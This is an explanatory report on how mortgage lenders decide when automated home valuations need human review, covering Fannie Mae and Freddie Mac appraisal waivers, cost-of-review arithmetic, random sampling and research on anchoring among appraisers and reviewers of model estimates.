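Rules based on property type are crude but easy to audit. The inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, gives one reason for them in the white paper *An Overview of Enterprise Appraisal Waivers* (2018). AVMs may be less reliable where homes differ in age and size, or where data is thin, as in some rural areas. Property type only roughly matches these conditions. For example, a two-family house in a row of identical ones may be easier to value than a detached house that several owners have altered.

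Some warnings concern recorded facts, such as a house recorded as having no bathroom, and a reviewer can often settle these quickly with a photograph or a phone call. But warnings only help if someone has to act on them. In two periods of 2013, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent nearly $20 billion on about 85,000 loans despite warnings or questions about the appraisals, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA-OIG* (2014). The inspector general recommended that the companies make lenders resolve the most important warnings before delivering a loan.

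Finally, the owner can challenge the figure, which American lenders call a request for reconsideration of value. Owners know things that no database contains, but they complain only about errors that hurt them, as with property tax appeals. In lending these are mostly undervaluations, so a lender that relied on challenges would hear about few of the overvaluations that cost it money.

### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac choose

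Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac combine several of these rules in software. A lender enters a loan in Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor and receives a list of the kinds of valuation that the company will accept. There are four main ones:

| Option | Who visits the property | Whose figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Value acceptance (Freddie Mac's version is ACE) | Nobody | The lender's estimate or the purchase price |
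| Value acceptance with property data (ACE+ PDR) | A trained data collector | The lender's estimate or the purchase price |
| Hybrid appraisal | Usually a data collector | The appraiser's |
| Traditional appraisal | The appraiser | The appraiser's |

#### Accepting a value without an appraisal

The first option has the strictest conditions. *B4-1.4-10, Value Acceptance* (2026), part of Fannie Mae's guide for lenders, limits it to one-unit homes, including condominiums. The exclusions include manufactured homes, renovation loans, properties with resale restrictions and anything priced or valued at $1 million or more. Desktop Underwriter must generally also find an earlier appraisal of the property in Fannie Mae's records. It disregards that appraisal if Collateral Underwriter, the company's program for checking appraisals, flagged it as an overvaluation or couldn't score it.

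Freddie Mac has relied more on its own AVM. FHFA OIG reported that in 2018 this model combined two estimates, one from repeat sales of the same homes and one from property characteristics. The company's current models also use existing appraisals, agents' listings and public records, according to Freddie Mac's *Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE)*. Both companies therefore need a supply of recent appraisals to decide when they can do without one. Freddie Mac responds to this concern by saying that most of its loans still come with an appraisal.

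If the lender takes up the offer, Fannie Mae accepts the lender's own figure as the value. If the lender in the running example had submitted $410,000 for a refinancing, then received and accepted an offer, the value would be $410,000, without an appraiser's opinion. The software only has to check whether the lender's figure is plausible, which is easier than estimating the value from scratch.

The lender must still order an appraisal if it knows something about the property that calls for one. It also may not accept offers selectively to Fannie Mae's disadvantage, for example only for houses it suspects an appraiser would value lower. Freddie Mac requires a property visit or an appraisal if there are serious defects such as an active roof leak, according to Pennymac's *Freddie Mac Bulletin 2025-1* (2025), a lender's summary of the rules. But a lender may not find out about such defects if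 it never sends anyone to the house.

#### Collecting data and moving up to an appraisal

Under Fannie Mae's *B4-1.4-11, Value Acceptance + Property Data* (2025), a trained collector records and photographs the inside and outside of the home. The lender then checks the data and photographs for structural problems and unfinished work. Nobody forms a new opinion of value, so the visit mainly helps the lender find defects that would make the property ineligible.

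A case can also go to an appraiser because of what the property data shows. Freddie Mac's *ACE+ PDR FAQ* lists four triggers: a building that is only proposed, no bedroom or bathroom above ground, less than 400 square feet of finished space above ground, and alterations for business use. The lender can often give the collected data to an appraiser for a hybrid appraisal instead of paying for a second visit. Pennymac explains in another summary that the appraiser must then inspect the property if the data is too limited or contains serious discrepancies that the appraiser can't reconcile.

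*B4-1.2-03, Hybrid Appraisals* (2025) lets the lender choose among the options Fannie Mae's software offers. The choice between a hybrid and a full appraisal may therefore depend as much on price, speed or the lender's own policy as on risk. Forward Lending's *Fannie Mae Product Matrix* (2026) rules out hybrids and requires a full appraisal when Fannie Mae offers value acceptance but the lender doesn't use it.

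Routing continues after an appraisal, when Collateral Underwriter gives it a risk score. If a hybrid appraisal scores 2.5 or less, an eligible lender gets relief from some of its liability for the value. Vendors use the same score to reduce human checking. In *How tech is helping appraisals keep pace with a shrinking workforce* (Sexton, 2026), an executive at Class Valuation, an appraisal company, says lenders' staff can skip much of the appraisal review on loans that the company's platform covers. The platform has limits on the loan amount and risk score. The company promises to compensate the lender if Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac makes it buy the loan back, but this doesn't protect a borrower who has paid too much for a house.

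#### How many loans skip the appraiser

FHFA announced that the limit on purchase loans eligible for a waiver, its term for acceptance without an appraisal, would rise from 80% to 90% of the property's value. With property data, the limit rose to 97%. Fannie Mae (2024) introduced the changes in early 2025 for main and second homes. If a loan is 90% of the estimated value, an estimate only about 11% too high makes the loan as large as the house is worth.

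Waiver use varies widely with the purpose of the loan. These shares for February 2026 come from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as reported in the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisals in 2026* (2026). They exclude the small group of loans with property data but no appraisal.

| Loan purpose | Fannie Mae: appraisal | Fannie Mae: waiver | Freddie Mac: appraisal | Freddie Mac: waiver |
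|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 85.7% | 11.4% | 77.6% | 19.9% |
| Refinancing without taking cash out | 49.1% | 47.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| Refinancing with cash taken out | 73.4% | 20.5% | 70.8% | 27.3% |

Lenders are using more appraisal waivers on riskier loans. By March 2026, about 9% of Fannie Mae's purchase loans for 80% to 90% of the property's value had a waiver, up from about 2% a year earlier, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026). That is a large increase, though the institute represents appraisers, who lose work when lenders use waivers.

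Freddie Mac found that loans with waivers had a 13.9% lower delinquency rate than otherwise similar loans with appraisals, not counting payment pauses during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is weaker support for waivers than it seems. Bosshardt and Doerner, two economists at FHFA, found that among eligible loans, waivers are more common for less risky borrowers. A comparison can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. Most borrowers also keep paying when their house is overvalued, so the lender's losses on loans that do default would be a better test of the valuations.

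Part of the case for hybrid appraisals comes from Freddie Mac (2026), which reports that they were about twice as likely as traditional ones to identify and report a property's condition according to the company's requirements. If so, a visit by the appraiser is not always the better way to collect facts. But the result concerns condition reports, and an accurate description of a house doesn't guarantee an accurate valuation.

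### Comparing the model with the person

Most routing rules pick out cases in which the model is likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, for example, the model keeps the cases in which it is confident and leaves the rest to a person. But a likely model error isn't enough to justify review, because the person may be no more accurate. Learning to defer means estimating, for each case, whether the model or the person is likely to be more accurate.

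The table shows four invented properties. Under selective prediction, the lender here sends a case to an appraiser if the model's expected error is above 10%. Under learning to defer, it sends the case if the appraiser's expected error is smaller than the model's.

| Property | Model's expected error | Appraiser's expected error | Selective prediction | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in a uniform block | 3% | 4% | Model | Model |
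| Recently renovated house | 8% | 4% | Model | Appraiser |
| Old farmhouse | 20% | 10% | Appraiser | Appraiser |
| Converted chapel | 25% | 27% | Appraiser | Model |

The renovated house goes to the appraiser even though the model's uncertainty is fairly low, because the appraiser will see the new kitchen on a visit. The chapel stays with the model because the appraiser has no good comparables either, and a second poor estimate wouldn't help the lender much. That doesn't make the model's figure safe to lend against, so the lender might offer a smaller loan or decline the application.

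To build such a system, a developer needs past sales that both the AVM and an appraiser valued independently. The developer trains one model to predict the size of the AVM's error from facts known before the sale, and another to predict the size of the appraiser's. The lender then sends a case to the appraiser when the expected gain in accuracy is worth the cost. A developer can also train the valuation model and the routing rule together, so that training focuses the model on the cases that won't go to an appraiser.

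Human error is hard to measure because appraisers who follow the contract price look more accurate than they are. A reviewer who has seen the AVM's estimate may also make different errors from an appraiser who works without it. Once the system is running, the lender collects human valuations only for the cases it sends to people, so it must send a random sample of the others to check whether the model should still handle them.

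### When review is worth its cost

A lender can decide whether to review a case by comparing the loss that review is likely to prevent with the price of the review. Write s for the chance of a serious error, c for the chance that the reviewer catches it, L for the loss avoided and K for the cost. Review pays when

s × c × L > K

Suppose the chance of a serious error is 2%, the loss from one is $20,000 and a review costs $150. If reviewers catch half the errors, each review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $200, which is more than it costs. If they catch a fifth, it prevents an average loss of only $80. Reviews break even when reviewers catch 37.5% of the errors. A lender that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate can't tell whether its reviews are worth paying for.

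The catch rate also differs between kinds of error. A reviewer with photographs might catch 90% of missing storeys but only 20% of misjudged neighbourhoods. With the same loss, a file with a 1% chance of a missing storey is worth $180 to review, and one with a 3% chance of a misjudged neighbourhood is worth $120. A lender that ranked files only by the chance of error would review the second file first, even though reviewing it is worth less.

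The loss must be averaged over all seriously misvalued loans, including those that borrowers repay in full. If a default on an overvalued house costs the lender $80,000 but only one such borrower in 20 defaults, the average loss is $4,000. Even a perfect reviewer would then be worth only $80 per file. This is a reasonable argument for waiving appraisals on safe refinancings, but it leaves out buyers who overpaid and applicants who were refused a loan because of an undervaluation. A lender that counts only its own losses will send few suspected undervaluations to a person.

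A full appraisal has to prevent larger losses to justify its cost. According to the Appraisal Institute, Fannie Mae estimates that skipping one saves about $550 on average. If a valuation has a 2% chance of error and an error loses $20,000, appraisals that caught every error would prevent an average loss of $400 per file, which is less than they cost. A cheaper desk review could select the files that need a full appraisal.

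#### The harm from wrong overrides

Reviewers also replace good estimates with bad ones. Write w for the chance that the reviewer wrongly overrides a sound estimate and H for the resulting harm. The full rule is

s × c × L − (1 − s) × w × H > K

This example has 49 sound estimates for every seriously wrong one, so even a low rate of wrong overrides matters. Suppose each wrong override causes $3,000 of harm, perhaps because a buyer loses a house. If reviewers catch half the serious errors and wrongly override 1% of sound estimates, the benefit falls from $200 to about $171 per file, which is still more than the $150 cost of review. If they wrongly override 2%, it falls to about $141, which is less than the cost.

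### Why random samples are also necessary

Reviewing only flagged cases can't reveal the errors that the routing rule misses. Suppose a lender has 10,000 valuations, of which 200 contain a serious error. Its rule flags 1,000 valuations, including 120 of those 200. Even if reviewers find all 120, the lender learns nothing about the other 80, which are among the 9,000 that the rule didn't flag. Some of those 80 will look reliable because the range is narrow, the models agree and the records are complete, though wrong.

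The problem gets worse if a developer uses only the reviewed files to improve the routing rule, because the software then learns to recognise the errors it already flags. If the lender judges the rule by the share of flagged files that contain errors, it may even narrow the rule and miss more errors.

A dip sample can find the remaining errors because every file has a chance of selection. The rules leave the sample size to the lender or firm, and the number of files it needs depends on how rare the errors are. If 2% of files contain a serious error, the chance that a random file contains none is 0.98, and the chance that n files all contain none is 0.98 to the power n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the lender needs

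0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.98 ≈ 148.3

It therefore has to check 149 files. Checking them at $150 each costs $22,350, or a little over $2 for each of the 10,000 valuations.

This calculation assumes that the checker recognises every serious error. If the checker recognises only half, they will find errors in 1% of files, and the lender needs a sample of 299. Finding one error in 149 files also shows only that errors exist. To measure a 2% error rate to within about one percentage point, the lender needs roughly 750 files.

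A sample drawn from all 10,000 files also repeats some work, because it includes flagged files that reviewers already see. The lender can draw a separate sample from the 9,000 unflagged files, where the error rate in this example is about 0.9%. A sample of 149 would have only a 74% chance of including an error, and the lender would need about 330 files for a 95% chance. To estimate the error rate for the whole batch, the lender has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size.

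### Workload and rare errors

The cost rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but the rate probably falls when reviewers have less time. Suppose a reviewer checks 15 files in an eight-hour day, spending 32 minutes on each, and catches half the serious errors. The lender then doubles the load to 30 files, and the reviewer catches only a fifth of the serious errors. If 2% of files contain a serious error, the number caught falls from 0.15 a day to 0.12. A lender with too few reviewers might do better to review only the files with the largest expected benefit.

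Staffing already affects which valuations a person reviews. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are introducing a new appraisal data format, which becomes compulsory for every lender in May 2027. A mortgage brokers' leader told Sexton that professional bodies expect 23% to 25% of field appraisers to leave rather than adopt it. McNamara (2026), in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, reports that two lenders are relying on waivers and in-house teams to avoid higher fees and delays. A shortage of appraisers raises the price of review, which is a legitimate part of the cost rule, but it doesn't make the unreviewed valuations more accurate.

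Reviewers may miss a larger share of serious errors when those errors are rare, even if they have enough time. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who checks 15 files a day sees a file with a serious error about once every three days, and may come to expect that the next file is fine. Experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, have found that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Valuation review is a different task, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

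A medical experiment shows how a pattern in a model's errors can affect people's reliance on it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people, most with little medical knowledge, to decide from lists of symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They gave a first answer, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. They did this 60 times with a system trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and 60 times with one trained mostly on dengue cases, which therefore suggested dengue far too often.

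Participants followed the unbalanced system less, even when its advice was right. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the correct answer 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced system. They also resisted wrong advice more often, keeping a correct first answer 75% of the time instead of 58%. They may have noticed the system's bias and discounted all its advice. A reviewer who has seen an AVM overvalue several run-down houses might similarly ignore its accurate valuations of other houses.

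But the bias still affected the participants. The researchers had told them that dengue was very rare in Europe, yet they answered dengue more often as the session with the unbalanced system went on, even in the answers they gave before seeing its advice on each case. They showed base-rate neglect, which means underusing information about how common something is. The researchers chose the cases so that half of each system's advice was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when errors are rare.

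Base-rate neglect could also affect how reviewers treat flags. In the example with 10,000 valuations, the rule flags 60% of the serious errors and only 9% of the sound estimates. Sound estimates are so much more common that 880 of the 1,000 flagged files are sound, but a reviewer who hears the two percentages may assume that most are wrong. A lender can reduce the risk of unnecessary overrides by telling reviewers what share of flagged files contain a serious error, which is about one in eight in this example. It should calculate that share from its own results and update it when the routing rule changes.

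## Designing the review so that the reviewer still judges

A reviewer who opens a file and sees a valuation of $400,000 at the top may never find out what they would have thought without it. In an experiment from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw 10 answered 25% on average, and people who saw 65 answered 45%.

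The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question, but an AVM's estimate contains information about the house, so a reviewer who moves toward it may be judging well or badly. The design of the review affects how often reviewers notice a wrong estimate and whether anyone can later tell good judgement from mere agreement.

### Anchoring in property valuation

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested the effect on house valuations. Students and estate agents toured a house and received information packets that were identical except for the asking price. In one experiment, agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while agents who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190.

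The anchoring index turns such results into a percentage:

index = (average estimate with high anchor − average estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The agents' index is $7,379 / $18,000, or 41%. An index of 0% would mean that the asking price had no effect, and 100% would mean that the two averages were as far apart as the two asking prices. The students' index was 48%, so professional experience did little to reduce the effect of the asking price.

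Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, tested 170 Polish property professionals, of whom 77 were licensed valuers. Five experts first valued a flat from a short description, and their average was 217,000 złoty. The researchers then gave participants the same description with one extra sentence stating a "proposed property price". For 90 people this was 139,000 złoty and for the other 80 it was 295,000, which is 36% below and 36% above the experts' average. The two groups' average valuations were 195,882 and 267,508 złoty:

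(267,508 − 195,882) / (295,000 − 139,000) = 71,626 / 156,000 ≈ 46%

The two groups' answers overlapped, but about three-quarters of the low group valued the flat below 219,000 złoty and about three-quarters of the high group valued it above 224,000. The high price seems to have had more effect. It moved the average 65% of the way from the experts' figure to the anchor, compared with 27% for the low price, though the experts' figure is a shaky baseline because it comes from only five people.

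The effect could well be smaller in a real review, because the participants had a simplified description with no location and nothing to inspect. The groups also differed, with 54% of the high group holding a valuer's licence compared with 38% of the low group.

Kazak and colleagues conclude that experience doesn't protect people from anchoring, but their calculation can't show this. They pooled both groups and correlated experience with the signed error of each valuation. If beginners followed both anchors closely, their overvaluations and undervaluations would largely cancel out, so the correlation would be close to zero even if more experienced people resisted the anchors.

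Other studies disagree about who is most susceptible. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (2019) reports an index of 67% for estate agents. In *Anchor effects in appraisals*, Palm and Bengtsson (2026) put high and low anchors into Swedish students' valuation exams. They found a statistically significant effect among students with a social science background but not among engineering students, and suggest that training in quantitative models helps. Such training may help, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the groups differ.

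#### Appraisers don't follow every number

Experiments on qualified appraisers have had more mixed results. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, asked apprentice and expert appraisers to value a vacant industrial site, and gave some of them an anonymous expert's earlier valuation. He expected strong evidence of anchoring, but the differences, though in the expected direction, weren't statistically significant.

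In *How valuers use the value opinions of others*, Diaz and Hansz (1997) again supplied an anonymous expert's valuation, but to appraisers who didn't know the area, and this time it influenced them. In *The use of reference points in valuation judgment*, Diaz and Hansz (2001) compared how several kinds of number affected appraisers, also in unfamiliar areas. The price agreed in an uncompleted sale of a comparable property had the most effect, followed by the agreed price of the property being valued and then other experts' opinions.

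Appraisers can also ignore a number they are shown. Cypher and Hansz (2003), in *Does assessed value influence market value judgments?*, found that a property's assessed value influenced people who weren't appraisers but not expert appraisers. Experts may need some reason to believe a figure before it affects them, so a lender might expect more anchoring when the model has a good reputation or the reviewer works at a desk hundreds of miles from the property.

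Appraisers can also infer from a number what value the client hopes for. In *The use of a pending mortgage reference point in valuation judgment*, Hansz (2004) gave American appraisers identical valuation problems but told only some of them about a pending mortgage. The two groups' valuations differed significantly. Hansz interprets this as a habit that appraisers develop, perhaps without noticing, from working for clients.

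### What happens when appraisers know the contract price

American home purchases provide field evidence on a much larger scale. The appraiser receives the sales contract before starting and must review it. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) covers 17 million purchase loans that Fannie Mae bought between 1992 and 2015. The appraisal was above the sale price in 64.5% of cases, equal to it in 32.3% and below it in fewer than 4%.

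Those figures exaggerate the pattern, because a low appraisal often leads the buyer to renegotiate the price or abandon the purchase. Comparisons with the original contract price show more low appraisals. FHFA found that 8.4% of appraisals were below that price in 2013 and 15.2% in 2021. National Mortgage Professional reports a usual share of 7% to 9% between 2013 and 2020, and attributes much of the later rise to fast-growing prices, which quickly made comparable sales out of date. So appraisers sometimes value a property below the contract price, but in most years more than 90% of appraisals meet or exceed it.

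A high share doesn't prove bias, since the agreed price is good evidence of market value. Eriksen's group ran a better test on 8,533 foreclosed homes that two appraisers had each visited within six months. Fannie Mae ordered the first appraisal before putting the home up for sale, so only the second appraiser could know the contract price, and did. Nobody repaired or altered the homes between visits.

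| Result | Contract price unknown | Contract price known |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal below the contract price | 55.3% | 7.3% |
| Appraisal exactly equal to it | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Appraisal within 10% of it | 60.6% | 84.3% |
| Average number of comparables | 6.4 | 3.8 |

The second appraisal was 4.2% higher on average, after allowing for changes in local prices. The difference built up in stages. Appraisers who knew the contract price were more likely to choose comparables whose average was above it, and then adjusted those sales' prices more favourably. They nearly always gave extra weight to the more expensive comparables if the adjusted average was still below the contract price, but rarely did so if it was already high enough.

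These were foreclosed homes, and the two appraisers worked for different clients, which could explain part of the gap. But the pattern was very similar in about 3.75 million other purchase appraisals, of which 92.4% were at or above the contract price.

Gallimore and Wolverton (1997), in *Price‐knowledge‐induced bias*, found the same mechanism in an experiment with American appraisers and British valuers. Those who knew a price could end up choosing comparables that weren't the best available. Each comparable in such a report may be genuine and each adjustment defensible, so a checker who reads only the finished report is unlikely to notice the biased selection.

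### When following the model is reasonable

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that not every move toward a model's answer is a bias. Someone who prices a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale of the three-bedroom house next door is using an anchor sensibly. A model's estimate can be just as useful a starting point.

Collins's main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that an AI system was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that seemed to confirm it, although in one experiment the system was only about 60% accurate on the main task. When the system was wrong, people who had its help did worse than those who worked alone. The researchers attribute this to anchoring. Collins replies that the participants had good reason to believe the system,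 and that its help improved their answers when it was right. Measures that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice.

A simple formula shows how far a reviewer should move. Suppose the reviewer's errors and the model's are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low. The most accurate combination gives the model this weight:

weight on model = variance of reviewer's errors / (variance of reviewer's errors + variance of model's errors)

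If the reviewer's and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 10%, the right weight on the model's value is 50%, and a reviewer who moves 46% of the way toward that value is almost exactly right. If the reviewer's standard deviation is 5% and the model's is 10%, the weight is 25 / (25 + 100), or 20%, and moving 46% is too much. An anchoring index therefore can't show on its own whether reviewers have made a mistake.

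To separate bias from good use of advice, a tester can vary how accurate the number is. Reviewers who use information well should move further toward an estimate from a model with a 4% median error than toward one from a model with a 15% median error, and shouldn't move at all toward a number they know to be random. By this standard, appraisers who rely more on another expert's opinion in unfamiliar areas may be behaving sensibly.

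The direction of the adjustments also helps explain them. Someone who treats the contract price as evidence should lower a valuation that is above it about as readily as they raise one that is below it. Eriksen's appraisers mostly raised their valuations, and no longer needed to once they reached the contract price. A wish to avoid trouble over the sale explains this pattern better than good use of information does.

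Collins thinks people more often rely on good models too little than too much. He reanalysed data from a 2018 forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues. Among people who chose to use the study's model, those who could change ten of its forecasts made larger errors than the model alone. A procedure that only makes reviewers more suspicious of the model could therefore do harm. Reviewers need help finding the cases where they know something the model doesn't.

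### A first estimate before the model's figure

The most direct protection is to have the reviewer record a value before seeing the model's. The reviewer then chooses comparables without a target, which removes the mechanism that Eriksen's group found. The file also contains the reviewer's initial value, which is needed to calculate the weight of advice, a measure of how far the reviewer moved toward the model's value.

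Asking reviewers for an estimate before they see the model's figure takes time, because a serious estimate requires most of the work of a valuation. If the lender allows five minutes, the reviewer will probably make a guess that provides little information. Hiding the model's figure also doesn't prevent the reviewer from looking up a published estimate such as Zillow's.

Reviewers may also anchor on their own earlier valuations. In *A Longitudinal Examination of the Appraisal Smoothing Hypothesis*, Diaz and Wolverton (1998) asked appraisers from Atlanta to value an imaginary apartment project in Phoenix. Eight months later the researchers changed some facts about the property and the market and asked for an update. The appraisers adjusted their figures too little compared with the values given by a fresh group from Atlanta. A reviewer who has committed to $440,000 might similarly discount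 good evidence for a lower value.

A lender can reduce this risk by calling the reviewer's first estimate provisional and never counting a later change as a mistake. It can also ask for a range, which is easier to revise without embarrassment. For high-value or difficult files, the first estimate is probably worth the time. For a simple flat of a type on which the model has a good record, checking the facts may be enough.

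### A range instead of a single figure

The software could show the reviewer a range, such as $340,000 to $460,000, instead of a single value of $400,000. The range shows how uncertain the model is, and a reviewer who arrives at $430,000 has less reason to feel that they have contradicted the model. Eriksen and colleagues similarly propose that investors accept appraisals that give a range within which a home might reasonably sell, because requiring a value to the exact dollar encourages appraisers to pick the contract price.

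They propose the band but don't test it, and there are reasons to doubt that it would remove anchoring. The range is symmetrical, so a reviewer can easily find the midpoint of $400,000. The ends may also become anchors, and a wide range can justify almost any figure. If the lender accepts any figure inside the range, a reviewer under pressure can write $455,000 and point out that it falls within the model's range.

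A range works better when the reviewer is asked whether the house belongs in its upper or lower half. The reviewer can look for facts that would decide this, such as a new roof or a busy road, and then supply the single value the lender needs to calculate the size of the loan.

### Comparable sales and missing facts

A reviewer is most useful when they know something that isn't in the model's data. The software can help by listing the facts the model used next to those from the inspection and marking the differences. A note such as "Recorded floor area 1,600 square feet, measured 1,700" gives the reviewer something definite to investigate, unlike a general instruction to check the valuation.

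Extra facts don't guarantee a better answer. In one of the student-grade experiments, participants could see three facts that the AI system lacked, including how long each student studied. According to Collins, they did only about as well as the system alone. As far as his account shows, nobody told them which facts the system lacked, so a list marking those facts might have helped.

The reviewer's facts may also be wrong. In the repeat appraisals, the two appraisers recorded different numbers of bedrooms for 8.7% of the homes. Their floor area measurements differed by more than 1% in 59.4% of cases, and they agreed on the home's condition in only 55.9% of cases. A correction to the model's data should therefore come with a measurement or photograph, especially if it moves the value in a direction somebody wants.

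Showing the model's comparables has similar advantages and risks. A reviewer may notice that a "similar" house backs onto a railway, or find a recent sale they had overlooked. But if the software shows only sales that support its estimate, the reviewer starts from the model's selection. The reviewer should therefore choose comparables first and then see both lists together. The software could also include the best-matching sales above and below the model's estimate, so the reviewer sees evidence against it as well as for it.

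### Explanations

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether understanding how a model works helps people find its mistakes. In a series of experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see how much the model added for each fact, while others saw only its prediction.

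People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its estimates more closely. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at correcting the large mistakes it made on unusual apartments, such as a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overloaded people and distracted them from what was unusual about the apartments.

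The participants weren't appraisers, and the models were far simpler than a modern AVM. A professional reviewer might immediately recognise three bathrooms in a small flat as an error. Even so, the result is a good reason to test an explanation before relying on it. A reviewer may learn more from a single line stating that the model's data include only two sales of similar homes than from a thorough-looking chart of 40 features and their contributions.

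Language models give a different sort of explanation, in fluent prose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

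Those questions had definite answers, unlike the value of a house, and language models have improved since. But the finding still supports showing sources instead of general reassurance. "The location is desirable and the condition is good" could accompany almost any figure. A link to the public record of a sale lets the reviewer check whether the sale happened and at what price. This helps only if the reviewer opens the link, and a long list of sources may look so convincing that reviewers don't check any of them.

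### Warnings and software that reduces anchoring

Some researchers have built valuation software to counteract anchoring. Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How (2019), in *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems*, adapted a German experiment to South Africa. Participants valued an imaginary property with either a standard program or one that offered decision support. They were prone to anchoring, and the support helped to reduce both the anchoring and the spread of the valuations, though less than the researchers had expected.

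Related tests in the two countries used a small office building and three versions of a program. One was an ordinary spreadsheet. Another added a graph and a written warning about anchoring, and the most elaborate combined warnings with help texts and a better layout. Software of this kind reduced anchoring, but when several features change together, a lender can't tell which of them helped and should be copied.

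Warnings are easy to add, and they can be specific. For example, the software might display that the model overvalued six of the last eight houses with flood damage, rather than a general notice about bias. A reviewer who sees the same general notice 15 times a day will probably stop reading it. A warning also doesn't include how far to adjust the estimate, so some reviewers may overcompensate and reject good estimates.

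Another technique is to consider the opposite. Before accepting a valuation of $400,000, the reviewer has to look for evidence that the house is worth clearly more or clearly less. Evans and colleagues describe this as a way to direct attention to evidence a person would otherwise miss, but they cite a warning that overusing it can make judgements less accurate. If the evidence strongly supports the model's valuation, a reviewer who must always produce an objection may start to believe a weak one.

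### Reasons for agreeing as well as overriding

Many review systems require a comment only when the reviewer changes the figure, so a reviewer can agree with one click but needs ten minutes to disagree. American appraisers have a similar incentive to agree with the contract price, because a lower valuation can delay the sale and lead to questions, while a matching one usually causes no trouble. A lender that wants independent judgement should make agreeing and disagreeing take about the same effort.

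A reviewer who agrees with the model's valuation gives a useful reason by citing evidence that could have led to a different answer. For example, a later checker can test "The floor area matches my measurement, and two sales since June support $395,000 to $410,000", but "Value appears reasonable" contains no facts about the house to check. Such records go beyond surveyors' and appraisers' general duties to document their work.

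Requiring written reasons has drawbacks. Reviewers who write the same sentence hundreds of times will copy and paste it. People are also good at justifying a conclusion they have already reached, as the choice of comparables to support contract prices suggests. The reviewer should therefore record the evidence before seeing the model's figure and explain the final decision afterwards. The lender could require full reasons for a random tenth of routine files, chosen after the reviewer has decided.

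#### Who reads the reasons

The effect of having to justify a decision depends on the audience. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know, and which cares about accuracy and how the decision was reached. If people know what answer the audience wants, they tend to give it.

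For a lender, this means reviewers shouldn't answer to a manager whose target is a 95% agreement rate, or to one who takes pride in overruling the software. It also means judging reviewers both on how carefully they used the evidence and on whether a valuation happened to be close to the sale price.

Feedback can itself create bias. *A Taxonomic Field Investigation into Induced Bias in Residential Real Estate Appraisals* (Diaz and Hansz, 2010) describes an experiment in which researchers told appraisers that an earlier valuation had been too low or too high, regardless of the truth. Those who heard "too low" raised their next valuation of an unrelated property, but those who heard "too high" didn't lower theirs. A lender should give reviewers feedback on a representative set of cases rather than relying on complaints, because disappointed borrowers would mostly complain that valuations are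 too low.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer catches more errors only if the two don't miss the same ones. The 1997 experiments suggest that an earlier expert's figure has little influence on appraisers who know the area and more on those who don't. The second reviewer should therefore see the facts and evidence but not the first reviewer's figure, particularly if neither works locally.

The cost rule from the previous section shows when this is worthwhile. Take the same example, with a 2% chance of a $20,000 error and a review that costs $150. If the first reviewer catches half the errors and the second independently catches half of the rest, the second prevents an average loss of

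0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $100

This average benefit is less than the cost of a second review. If the lender sends only files with a 4% chance of error to a second reviewer, the average benefit is $200, which exceeds the cost. A sensible trigger might be a large gap between the first reviewer's initial and final figures, or between the final figure and the model's.

When two reviewers disagree, averaging their figures is quick but can hide the cause. If one counted an extension and the other didn't, the average includes half the extension's value. They should first compare facts, then comparables, and average their figures only to settle any difference that remains.

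### Independence from the people who want the deal

None of these measures will help much if the reviewer's income depends on a particular answer. In Diaz and Hansz's field test, a homeowner in Arlington, Texas, hired six appraisers in pairs over five months. One member of each pair received no target, while the other heard that the owner needed a value of at least $150,000 to get a loan.

| Pair | No target | Told that $150,000 was needed |
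|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | $128,000 | $156,000 |
| December 2003 | $124,000 | $150,000 |
| March 2004 | $137,000 | $150,000 |

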